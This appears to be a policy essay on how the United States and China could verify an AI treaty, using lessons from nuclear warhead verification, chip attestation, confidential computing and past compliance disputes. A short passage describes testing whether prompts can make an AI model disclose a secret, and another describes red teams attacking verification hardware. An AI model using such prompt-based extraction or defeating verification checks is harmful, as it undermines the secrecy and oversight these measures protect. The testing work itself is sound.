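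Researchers can also test what an adversary learns, since counting bits doesn't show whether the information matters. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) does this for AI research agents that use private documents while searching openly. An adversary states what it thinks it has learned, and a judge compares each claim with a hidden list of private facts. A claim of "40 dollars" fully matches a hidden answer of "$40", but a vague statement that would be plausible anyway doesn't count. Governments could test compliance reports in a similar way. For example, if analysts with satellite images and news stories could correctly date 30 percent of a company's large experiments, and a year of compliance reports raised this to 70 percent, the 40-point increase would measure how much the reports revealed.

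A test that finds no leak provides only limited reassurance. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that makes an AI model disclose a secret from certifying that every prompt in a declared set keeps the chance of disclosure below a limit. If testers try 1,000 prompts at random and none leaks the secret, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of prompts would leak it. A rival would choose its prompts deliberately and might need only one that works.

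Some companies have begun to try minimal disclosure. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their test questions. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that some proprietary code remained closed to inspection and that Google's own services signed and checked the evidence. The arrangement added less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and most of the expense went on legal agreements and code review. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes checking a rival's data centre by having each side supply computers it trusts to repeat the recorded work, then comparing the results confidentially.

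Google and its evaluators both wanted their test to succeed, but an intelligence service would want to learn as much as it could. It would combine each compliance report with satellite images, intercepted messages and company job advertisements, so no test of the reports alone can establish a limit on what it could learn. The host can reduce the risk by insisting that inspectors delete raw data as soon as both sides have settled the question it was collected to answer, but then neither side could recheck the data if a new doubt arose.

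## Whose instruments and chips both sides would believe

A host that wants inspectors to delete raw data has to know that their equipment deletes it. The inspectors worry that the host could make equipment kept in its building show whatever the host wants. In arms control, certification is the host's assurance that an instrument doesn't leak secrets, and authentication is the inspectors' assurance that its readings are genuine.

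A step that reassures one side about an instrument can make the other side trust it less. Suppose American inspectors bring a power meter to a data centre in Guizhou. They trust it because they built it, but Chinese engineers want to open it and look for a hidden transmitter. If the engineers keep it for a week, the Americans can't be sure they are getting the same meter back. If Chinese engineers build the meter instead, they no longer worry about leaks, but the Americans worry about false readings. After the inspection, the Americans would like to take the meter home and check it for tampering, but the Chinese may refuse because its memory could hold a month of readings from a sensitive site.

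Nuclear scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s. Past treaties counted missiles and bombers, and the scientists wanted a way to verify the warheads themselves. But an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to know that it is real may also learn how to build one. Their work has stayed in laboratories and exercises. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

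### Plutonium behind a barrier

The American and Russian energy ministers and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency launched the Trilateral Initiative in Vienna in September 1996 (Nicholas 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). They wanted the agency to verify plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Some of it was still in the form of warhead parts, and converting it all to unclassified forms first could have taken decades. Shea (2001), who headed the agency's office for the initiative, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every measurement method the agency used and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

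They chose an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. A neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector would examine a container inside a shielded enclosure. A computer inside would compare each result with an unclassified reference value and show the inspector only whether it was above or below. The tests covered whether plutonium was present, whether its mass met a minimum, and whether its mixture of isotopes met agreed limits. If anyone opened the enclosure, a watchdog circuit would disable the system.

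The host country would build and certify each instrument. This addressed the host's worry but prevented the IAEA from using its normal methods of authentication. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". One partial solution was to test each instrument on a set of plutonium samples, some designed to pass each test and others to fail. If the instrument gave the right result for every sample, inspectors would know that it worked at that moment. But a hidden switch could make it work properly on the samples and then pass whatever the host put in front of it. Inspectors would also have to rely on samples certified by the host's security officials.

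Even an instrument that worked as claimed could have missed some cheating. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. For example, if the minimum mass were two kilograms (an invented figure), the host could remove half the plutonium from a four-kilogram part and still get a green light.

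By late 2001 the parties were on the ninth draft of a model agreement and were arranging contracts for the first complete instrument, but they had not settled who would pay for inspections. The initiative ended in 2002 because political priorities in Washington and Moscow had changed. By then, neither country had made a legal commitment, and no one had learned whether the agency could authenticate an instrument that the host had built. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

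### Two allies build one instrument

Britain and Norway started again in 2007, this time designing the instrument together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British could not show the Norwegians anything classified, and the two countries had to design the whole instrument without classified information.

The result was a small battery-powered information barrier made from ordinary commercial parts. It measured gamma rays from a sample and reported only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. A ratio above the threshold is a sign of weapons-grade material. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes tests in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams. The team then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. The instrument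 could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory.

The team also wrote two versions of the software that did the same mathematics, one in Ada and one in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a separate program has to translate it into the machine's instructions, and an inspector has to trust that program too. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions.

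Britain and Norway called the instrument a research tool, and it wasn't tied to any treaty. They also hadn't worked out how to interpret a pass or a fail for an unknown object outside the laboratory. A 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site had shown why this was difficult. British staff played the hosts and Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts could fool the detector, so they left without a workable inspection strategy.

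Another exercise, between the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011, led to a dispute over who could check the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a review of it by two Los Alamos scientists. The team playing the inspectors didn't expect to have to justify their authentication tests. The hosts expected an equal part in those tests, partly because a badly run test could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and their refusals made the hosts doubt the inspectors' willingness to cooperate. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* defines equipment authentication as something both parties approve, which is close to what the hosts expected. If two close allies could disagree about this in a rehearsal, American and Chinese teams would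 need to write down beforehand who may test what, and who may watch.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead presented for dismantlement is the same as a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is real, for example because they picked it from a deployed missile.

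The method uses detectors filled with a gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Suppose a neutron beam would leave 1,000 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 300 with a genuine warhead in front of it. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds 700 bubbles. The inspectors then put the warhead in front of it and turn on the beam. If the warhead is genuine, the total is about 1,000. The host prepares every detector this way, so a genuine warhead produces a flat image, with about 1,000 bubbles everywhere, that the inspectors could have predicted beforehand. A fake that let through enough neutrons to add 400 bubbles would bring the total to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so the difference would stand out.

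A host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match the fake. So the host has to bring two sets of detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the inspected warhead, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with which. If the host has matched one set to the fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors will swap them, and both images will look wrong. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Cheating could also expose the host's secrets, because a mismatched image is no longer flat and may show something about the warhead.

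In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried this in a laboratory with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. They hid the cubes under a hood and used seven detectors, with about 1,200 bubbles in each. An identical arrangement of cubes gave a flat image. They also tested four altered arrangements and easily detected three. In the fourth, they had replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3 percent of the time. They recommended repeating such a test or using a stricter criterion.

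They also calculated the odds for larger inspections. With ten items, a cheat who prepares a matching set of detectors for each fake has a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors happen to assign the sets in a way that hides the cheating. Otherwise at least one mismatch occurs, and if a test misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the chance of escaping is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Further rounds reduce it.

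This addresses the host's worry much better than an information barrier does, because the instrument makes no secret measurement that it could leak. The detectors are also not electronic, so they have no circuitry in which to hide a switch. But cubes are much simpler than warheads, and inspectors still have to be sure that the reference warhead is real and that nobody has swapped it. No treaty has used the method, because none has required countries to show individual warheads to inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

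According to Kowitt and colleagues, a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposes a zero-knowledge warhead check that uses deep learning. So at least some specialists in both countries already approach warhead verification in similar terms. The method wouldn't transfer easily to AI, because it shows that two objects are the same, whereas a compute threshold depends on how large a training run was.

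### Who made the chip that signed the statement

The same problem is harder to solve with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its work. The signature shows that someone used a particular secret key. To believe the statement, a government also has to trust that the chip's designer added no hidden functions, that the factory built the chip as designed, and that nobody who has handled the key copied it.

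On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks", or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking their location and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

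A company's ability to build a tracking function is poor evidence that the H20 had one. Beijing may also have had commercial and political motives, since Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier and China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia's denial can't settle the matter for a government that thinks Washington could order an American company to lie. Chinese engineers couldn't settle it by taking a chip apart, either. The H20 belongs to a generation of Nvidia chips with about 80 billion transistors, and Kowitt and colleagues say that current inspection techniques can't rule out undeclared logic even in chips with only millions.

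American politicians had made the suspicion more believable. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some members of Congress wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Its supporters wanted to stop smuggling, but the checks could use the same exchange of signed messages that would help inspectors confirm where a declared chip is. Beijing has little reason to accept this technique as a neutral treaty instrument if the United States first uses it to enforce export controls.

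The remote shutdown is more serious than the tracking because it would let one side disable the other's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A treaty could go further by allowing chips to sign reports but forbidding any remote way to stop them, although China would still have to confirm that no such function existed.

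Chinese authorities have encouraged companies to buy domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. That gives Beijing more control over its computing, but it doesn't help Washington trust data from the chips. The table shows how the doubts vary with the chip and its location.

| Chips | The inspecting side's doubt | The host's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Washington fears that Chinese engineers have extracted a key or altered the chip | Beijing fears that the chip reports more than agreed or can be shut down from abroad |
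| Nvidia chips in the United States | Beijing fears that Nvidia or the operator has helped to falsify the statement | Washington fears leaks to China but can question the chip's designer |
| Chinese chips in China | Washington fears that the designer and operator both follow Beijing's orders | Beijing fears leaks to the United States but can question the chip's designer |

The bottom row is the same as the Trilateral arrangement, in which the host builds the instrument and the inspector cannot be sure whether to trust it. The top row is not much better for Washington, even though Washington has more influence over the designer. Researchers with physical access have already defeated the protections on some chips, and a government would have its chips in its own buildings for years.

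### Random choice and simple parts

Random choice can protect an inspector or a host from equipment that the other side has altered. In a procedure that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply *n* copies of an instrument. The host picks all but two at random, takes them apart and looks for anything suspicious. Both sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspectors have tampered with two copies, the chance that both survive is

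2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)],

which is about 0.5 percent for twenty copies. That figure is less comforting than it looks. If one altered copy is enough to leak a secret, its chance of surviving is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent, so the host would want many more copies.

The method also assumes that the host can recognise tampering. It probably can't with an advanced chip, and a flaw in the design would be in every copy, whichever ones were chosen. Random choice therefore means that neither side has to trust the other's good faith, but each has to rely on its own examiners, and the equipment must be simple enough for them to examine.

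In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) turned to old hardware for equipment both sides could trust. They built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Its features are large enough to examine, and its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections because they didn't know it would be used for them. Both sides still have to check that the chip is an old 6502 and not a modern imitation, and they have to trust the new software written for it.

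Kowitt and colleagues removed the software as well. Their barrier has about 500 electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors about a centimetre across, and none are programmable. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different speeds, and slow neutrons arrive later than fast ones, so the circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within a window of a few microseconds that the parties have agreed on. It shows the total on a row of lights. Only fifteen of the parts carry the raw signal, so the host's security officers know which ones to inspect.

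In a test, the researchers used highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. They compared the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons with the count in a window where it doesn't. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a gap about six times the measurement uncertainty. An extra uranium foil, whose thickness the host would keep secret, disguised how much uranium was in the item. The team didn't test a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also left open how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the power supply. A cheat might prefer to interfere with those parts if the circuit was too simple to tamper with unnoticed.

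In an AI agreement, simple electronics would be enough for a power meter. A 6502 processor could add up two readings a second and light a lamp if the monthly total passed an agreed limit. It could not re-run part of a training job, because that takes modern chips. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to agree on a power meter than on hardware for re-running training, even though re-running gives more informative evidence.

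### Building it together and publishing the design

Joint construction lets each side watch the other's engineers at every step. Harack and colleagues propose data-centre hardware that does only verification, and a data centre that both sides have checked. Such hardware has fewer functions to examine than a general-purpose computer. Baker and colleagues suggest small groups of machines that both sides guard, where inspectors could analyse records confidentially.

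Guards from both countries can watch a room, but they can't see what a company built into a chip before it arrived. Beijing has to trust Nvidia if the shared machines use its chips, and Washington has the same problem with Huawei's. Buying chips at random from ordinary commercial stock would make it harder to slip in a few altered ones, but it wouldn't reveal a function that the maker had built into all of them.

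Publishing a verification chip's complete design would reduce that dependence on the designer, because engineers in both countries and elsewhere could search it for hidden functions. But the factory that makes the chip could still add something that isn't in the published design. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC applies American export rules, so Beijing may not consider it neutral, and Washington would object to a factory in China. The two sides could order the same simple chip from TSMC and a Chinese factory and compare the results, so that a cheat would have to corrupt both factories in the same way. This might be affordable for a small, slow chip.

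### Each side uses its own machines

The two governments could also each supply computers to repeat a sample of the recorded work, as Cankaya proposes. They would then have to agree only on the comparison, without having to find a machine they both trust. If an American and a Chinese machine both reproduce the recorded result, each government can rely on its own machine's result.

This removes most of the inspectors' problem but makes the host's worse, because the inspectors' computer now has to receive the host's model weights and data. The host could keep the computer in a shielded room without a network connection and destroy its storage afterwards, but would then be relying on its own guards and the shielding. The inspectors would have to trust their seals, since their computer would spend years in the other country. Both sides would also need to agree on how large a difference between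 the two machines' results rounding could explain. If the results differed by more than that, each side would probably blame the other's machine.

Even so, this may be the most promising approach for two countries with separate chip industries. It would work with the hardware each already has, so China's move to its own chips would matter less. Amodo, a hardware company that develops verification equipment, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a trial system for recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Its business gives it an interest in the idea's success.

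### Code that both sides have read

In privacy-preserving computation, the parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that this improves on human inspectors, who remember whatever they see. Both sides can read the program line by line and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond the agreed answer.

He describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, which each kept hidden from the others. An inspector may have secrets to protect too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train a model to pass. Both sides can see the program while the questions remain private,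 but the host then has to accept a test it can't fully see.

The demonstration depended on confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while a program runs. Nvidia's recent chips support it. Reading the program removes the need to trust whoever wrote it, but both sides still have to trust the chip to run that program and keep the data hidden. Harack thinks existing products are probably good enough for commercial models. He doubts that they would protect state secrets, because their designers didn't have the United States or China in mind as attackers.

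For those secrets he suggests combining hashes with a neutral data centre, a very secure building that both governments oversee. The host's computers would hash each job as it ran, and the host would later bring the records to the neutral data centre. Machines there would check the records against the hashes and run the agreed tests. This protects the tests and the records while inspectors use them, but the hashes still come from the host's own hardware. If that hardware fails to hash a job, the neutral machines will verify the records without detecting that they are incomplete. The inspectors would still need to trust the device that makes the hashes, and the two governments would still need chips for the neutral data centre.

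Attempts to break verification systems should show how much trust in them is justified. Amodo describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of Nvidia H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes, so their results are much better evidence than a maker's assurance. Beijing would probably learn more if Chinese engineers could choose some of the attacks, and Washington would learn more from a similar test on Huawei's chips.

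## Who decides what doubtful evidence means

Two governments can trust the same instrument reading and still reach different conclusions, because each combines the reading with what it already believed about the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how far apart their conclusions can be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection catches cheating 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It raises an alarm at the building in Guizhou. Beijing ordered no forbidden training there and sees only a 5 percent chance that a company is doing some behind its back. Washington had put the chance of cheating at 50 percent. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

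odds after = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the site is cheating ÷ chance of an alarm if it is honest).

The fraction in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so Beijing's odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19 and Washington's from 1:1 to 18:1. For a clean report, the fraction is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105.

| | Suspicion before | After an alarm | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
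| Washington | 50% | 95% | 10% |

Both governments saw the same evidence and reasoned correctly, yet after the alarm Beijing thinks guilt is about as likely as innocence, while Washington is nearly certain of guilt. A clean report causes less trouble because it leaves both governments at least 90 percent sure of compliance. That would be enough for a government that needs to be 80 percent sure, as in the earlier example of mutual restraint.

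Rivals may also dispute the error rates. If Washington thinks the inspection catches half of all cheating, a clean report lowers its suspicion only to 34 percent. If Beijing thinks 30 percent of honest sites would set off the alarm, an alarm raises its suspicion only to 14 percent. Joint tests can settle such disputes, as they did for the size of Soviet nuclear explosions, but no test can show how much Washington should have distrusted Beijing to begin with.

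More evidence brings the two estimates closer together. A second, independent alarm would raise Beijing's estimate to 94 percent and Washington's to 99.7 percent. If one badly adjusted sensor produced both alarms, the second would add almost nothing. So it matters a lot what happens after a first alarm and who decides when the evidence is sufficient.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In December 1972 Washington and Moscow set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes how it worked. Each government sent a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their proceedings private. The American side followed instructions that the president had approved. The commission had no neutral member to break a tie, so it couldn't rule that either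 side had violated a treaty. But it cleared up misunderstandings quite well, and by June 1974 the commissioners had agreed on detailed procedures for dismantling old launchers.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was a much harder case. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). An early-warning radar with that position and direction would have broken the treaty, but the treaty made an exception for radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify agreements. Photographs could establish the radar's location and direction, but the exception depended on its purpose.

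Moscow used the exception. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) draws on a secret American report to describe the 1983 exchange in the commission. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to halt construction until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would follow manned spacecraft and help to verify obligations in space. Ellis replied that a radar with that location and orientation couldn't observe the launch or landing of Soviet spacecraft. He added that it looked like other radars that Moscow itself had identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. His answer was strong because it tested the Soviet explanation against facts both sides could check, but nobody in the commission had the authority to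 accept it.

In September 1987 the Soviets let three American congressmen, four of their staff and two scientists spend four hours at the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs and concluded that the radar was not a violation "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They found that it was shoddily built, at least two years from completion and unprotected against a nuclear blast. The State Department did not change its position. The Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* pointed out that the ABM Treaty also counted radars under construction. The visitors had collected excellent evidence about whether the radar could direct a missile defence, but the breach was in its location and orientation, and the visit could add nothing to what satellites had shown about those in 1983.

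Some Soviet officials agreed with the Americans in private. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. An internal Soviet paper, which the university published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, answered the American charge with a complaint about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside US territory.

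Washington eventually gave Moscow a reason to stop denying the violation. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States said that it could not conclude any new treaty on strategic or space weapons while the radar existed, and that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, first offered to let international staff run the radar. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that Moscow would tear it down, and the next month he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders, who had needed time to learn "the whole truth". Beijing's 5 percent in the example above allows for the same possibility, that a government doesn't know what is happening on its own territory.

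Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the defence ministry built the radar inland to save money, because the permitted location in the far north had terrible weather and no infrastructure. American hardliners were right that the radar was a violation, but they were probably wrong to take it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

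### A missile that both governments described differently

The INF Treaty also had a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, which was even less able to settle a dispute. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The missile was the 9M729.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing to reporters in late 2018, explained that the American case depended on combining two sets of test flights. The treaty let each side test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put them on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either set of flights could look legal by itself. Together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance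 from a mobile launcher, but only if both sets used the same missile, and outsiders had to take the word of American intelligence for that.

Washington shared a good deal of information with Moscow. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists the coordinates of tests, the companies that developed the missile and Russia's own name for the launcher's chassis. Washington was reluctant to reveal how it had detected the violation, and Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information in order to find out. An innocent government would also want to see the evidence against it, so the demand alone is weak evidence of guilt. Russia's other conduct is stronger evidence. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published the name 9M729 in late 2017, and it then claimed a maximum range of less than 480 kilometres.

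The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. In January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it couldn't reach a forbidden range. In return, they wanted the Americans to show that missile-defence launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia displayed the canister anyway on 23 January. The military attachés of the United States, Britain, France and Germany declined to attend, according to RFE/RL.

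Bayes' rule helps explain why the display persuaded so few people. A closed canister looks much the same whether the missile inside can fly 480 kilometres or 2,000, so seeing it should barely change the odds that the missile is legal. Even a demonstration flight would have had this weakness, since Russia could have flown a long-range missile a short distance. A joint examination of the fuel tank and engine might have provided useful evidence, but it would have exposed the design of a missile that Russia considered legal.

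James Mattis wrote in early 2017, before he became defence secretary, that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Under a strict reading of Paul Nitze's test, the treaty might therefore have survived the violation, but it lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after Washington gave notice.

Evidence that outsiders could examine came six years too late to inform decisions about the treaty. The Moscow Times (2025) reported a Ukrainian account that a 9M729 flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025 and killed four people in the Lviv region of Ukraine. Analysts reviewed images of debris marked with the missile's name. The account comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019, but the account fits the American charge much better than the Russian denial.

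Krepon compares the missile with the Krasnoyarsk radar. He guesses that the Russian military wanted back what Gorbachev had given up, and notes that Donald Trump was easily persuaded to leave the treaty. He calls this speculative, but the situation did differ from 1989, when Gorbachev wanted another agreement that he could get only by conceding. In 2019 neither president wanted the treaty enough to give something up for it.

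### The search of the Yinhe

China has its own reason to distrust American intelligence. In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make chemical weapons. The United States didn't publish its evidence. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and Washington pressed governments in the region to keep it out of their ports. China's president, Jiang Zemin, personally assured the Americans that the chemicals weren't on board.

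The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so no organisation had the job of deciding who was right. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, the governments improvised an inspection. Saudi Arabia let the ship dock at Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo with American experts as technical advisers. They found neither chemical and signed a report saying so in early September. Washington accepted the result but wouldn't apologise, saying that it had acted in good faith on several sources that all turned out to be wrong. Beijing demanded compensation but didn't get it.

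The search settled the facts because a ship is a closed container with a fixed list of contents. Once inspectors had checked the cargo, hardly anyone could argue that they had looked in the wrong place. Both sides also had representatives present, and a third party hosted the search. An AI agreement could reproduce most of these conditions for a named building, but not for a whole country.

The improvised procedure took about six weeks from accusation to report. That was tolerable for chemicals in a container, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in 33 days. The affair also gives Chinese officials a reason to put the false-alarm rate of American intelligence well above whatever figure Washington offers, because it showed that several American sources could all be wrong about one ship.

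### Findings about chemical attacks in Syria

Once the convention took effect, inspectors had their own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Reports of attacks continued, and the OPCW began sending fact-finding missions in 2014. Their instructions allowed them to determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not to name the attacker. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint panel with the OPCW to identify the attackers.

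The arrangement broke down over Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where sarin killed dozens of people in April 2017. Investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on witnesses, videos, medical records and samples that other people had collected, and compared the sarin's chemistry with that of Syria's old stockpile. The panel concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that no one had gone to the scene and that the samples had passed through unknown hands. It vetoed extensions of the panel's mandate in October and November 2017, and the panel closed.

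The objection about samples had some force, because inspectors can't be sure where a sample came from unless they collected it themselves. But the chemical match was harder to explain away, and Russia chose to end the investigation rather than improve it. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia and China opposed, to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers.

An attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 tested the staff's authority in another way. Inspectors reached Douma about a week after they arrived in Syria, and their 2019 report found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached this conclusion, and leaked documents made the argument public. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW criticised the two men for breaching confidentiality and said they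 hadn't seen all the evidence. In 2023 OPCW investigators attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter, but Russia continued to cite the dissenters. Their disagreement would probably have done less damage if the original report had set it out and answered it, since leaks make even a weak objection look like something the organisation was hiding.

In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with China again among those opposed. The findings led to a penalty because a large majority could outvote Syria and its supporters. An agreement between two countries has no such majority, because the accused country controls half the votes.

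### What Washington published about copied models

The two governments are already having an argument of this type about distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers everywhere use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American officials say Chinese companies use it to copy American models without permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic made such accusations early in 2026, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July a senior White House official said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had secretly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to develop its Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions, as Expansión's *La guerra tecnológica escala* (2026) reported.

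The most detailed charge came on 8 September, twelve days before Bessent proposed the incident alerts. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory also listed which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the advisory's claim that such campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

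China's commerce ministry responded the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a common, neutral practice, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It said American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and it accused those companies of writing unfair geographic restrictions into their terms of use. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies but also offered constructive talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

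Much of this exchange is about rules rather than facts. Beijing's defence that everyone distils models doesn't contradict the claim that these six companies did it on a huge scale. Washington regards the practice as theft, but the two governments have no agreement defining when learning from a rival's product becomes a violation. The charge that Beijing probably knew is separate, and the agencies' use of "likely" shows that they inferred it.

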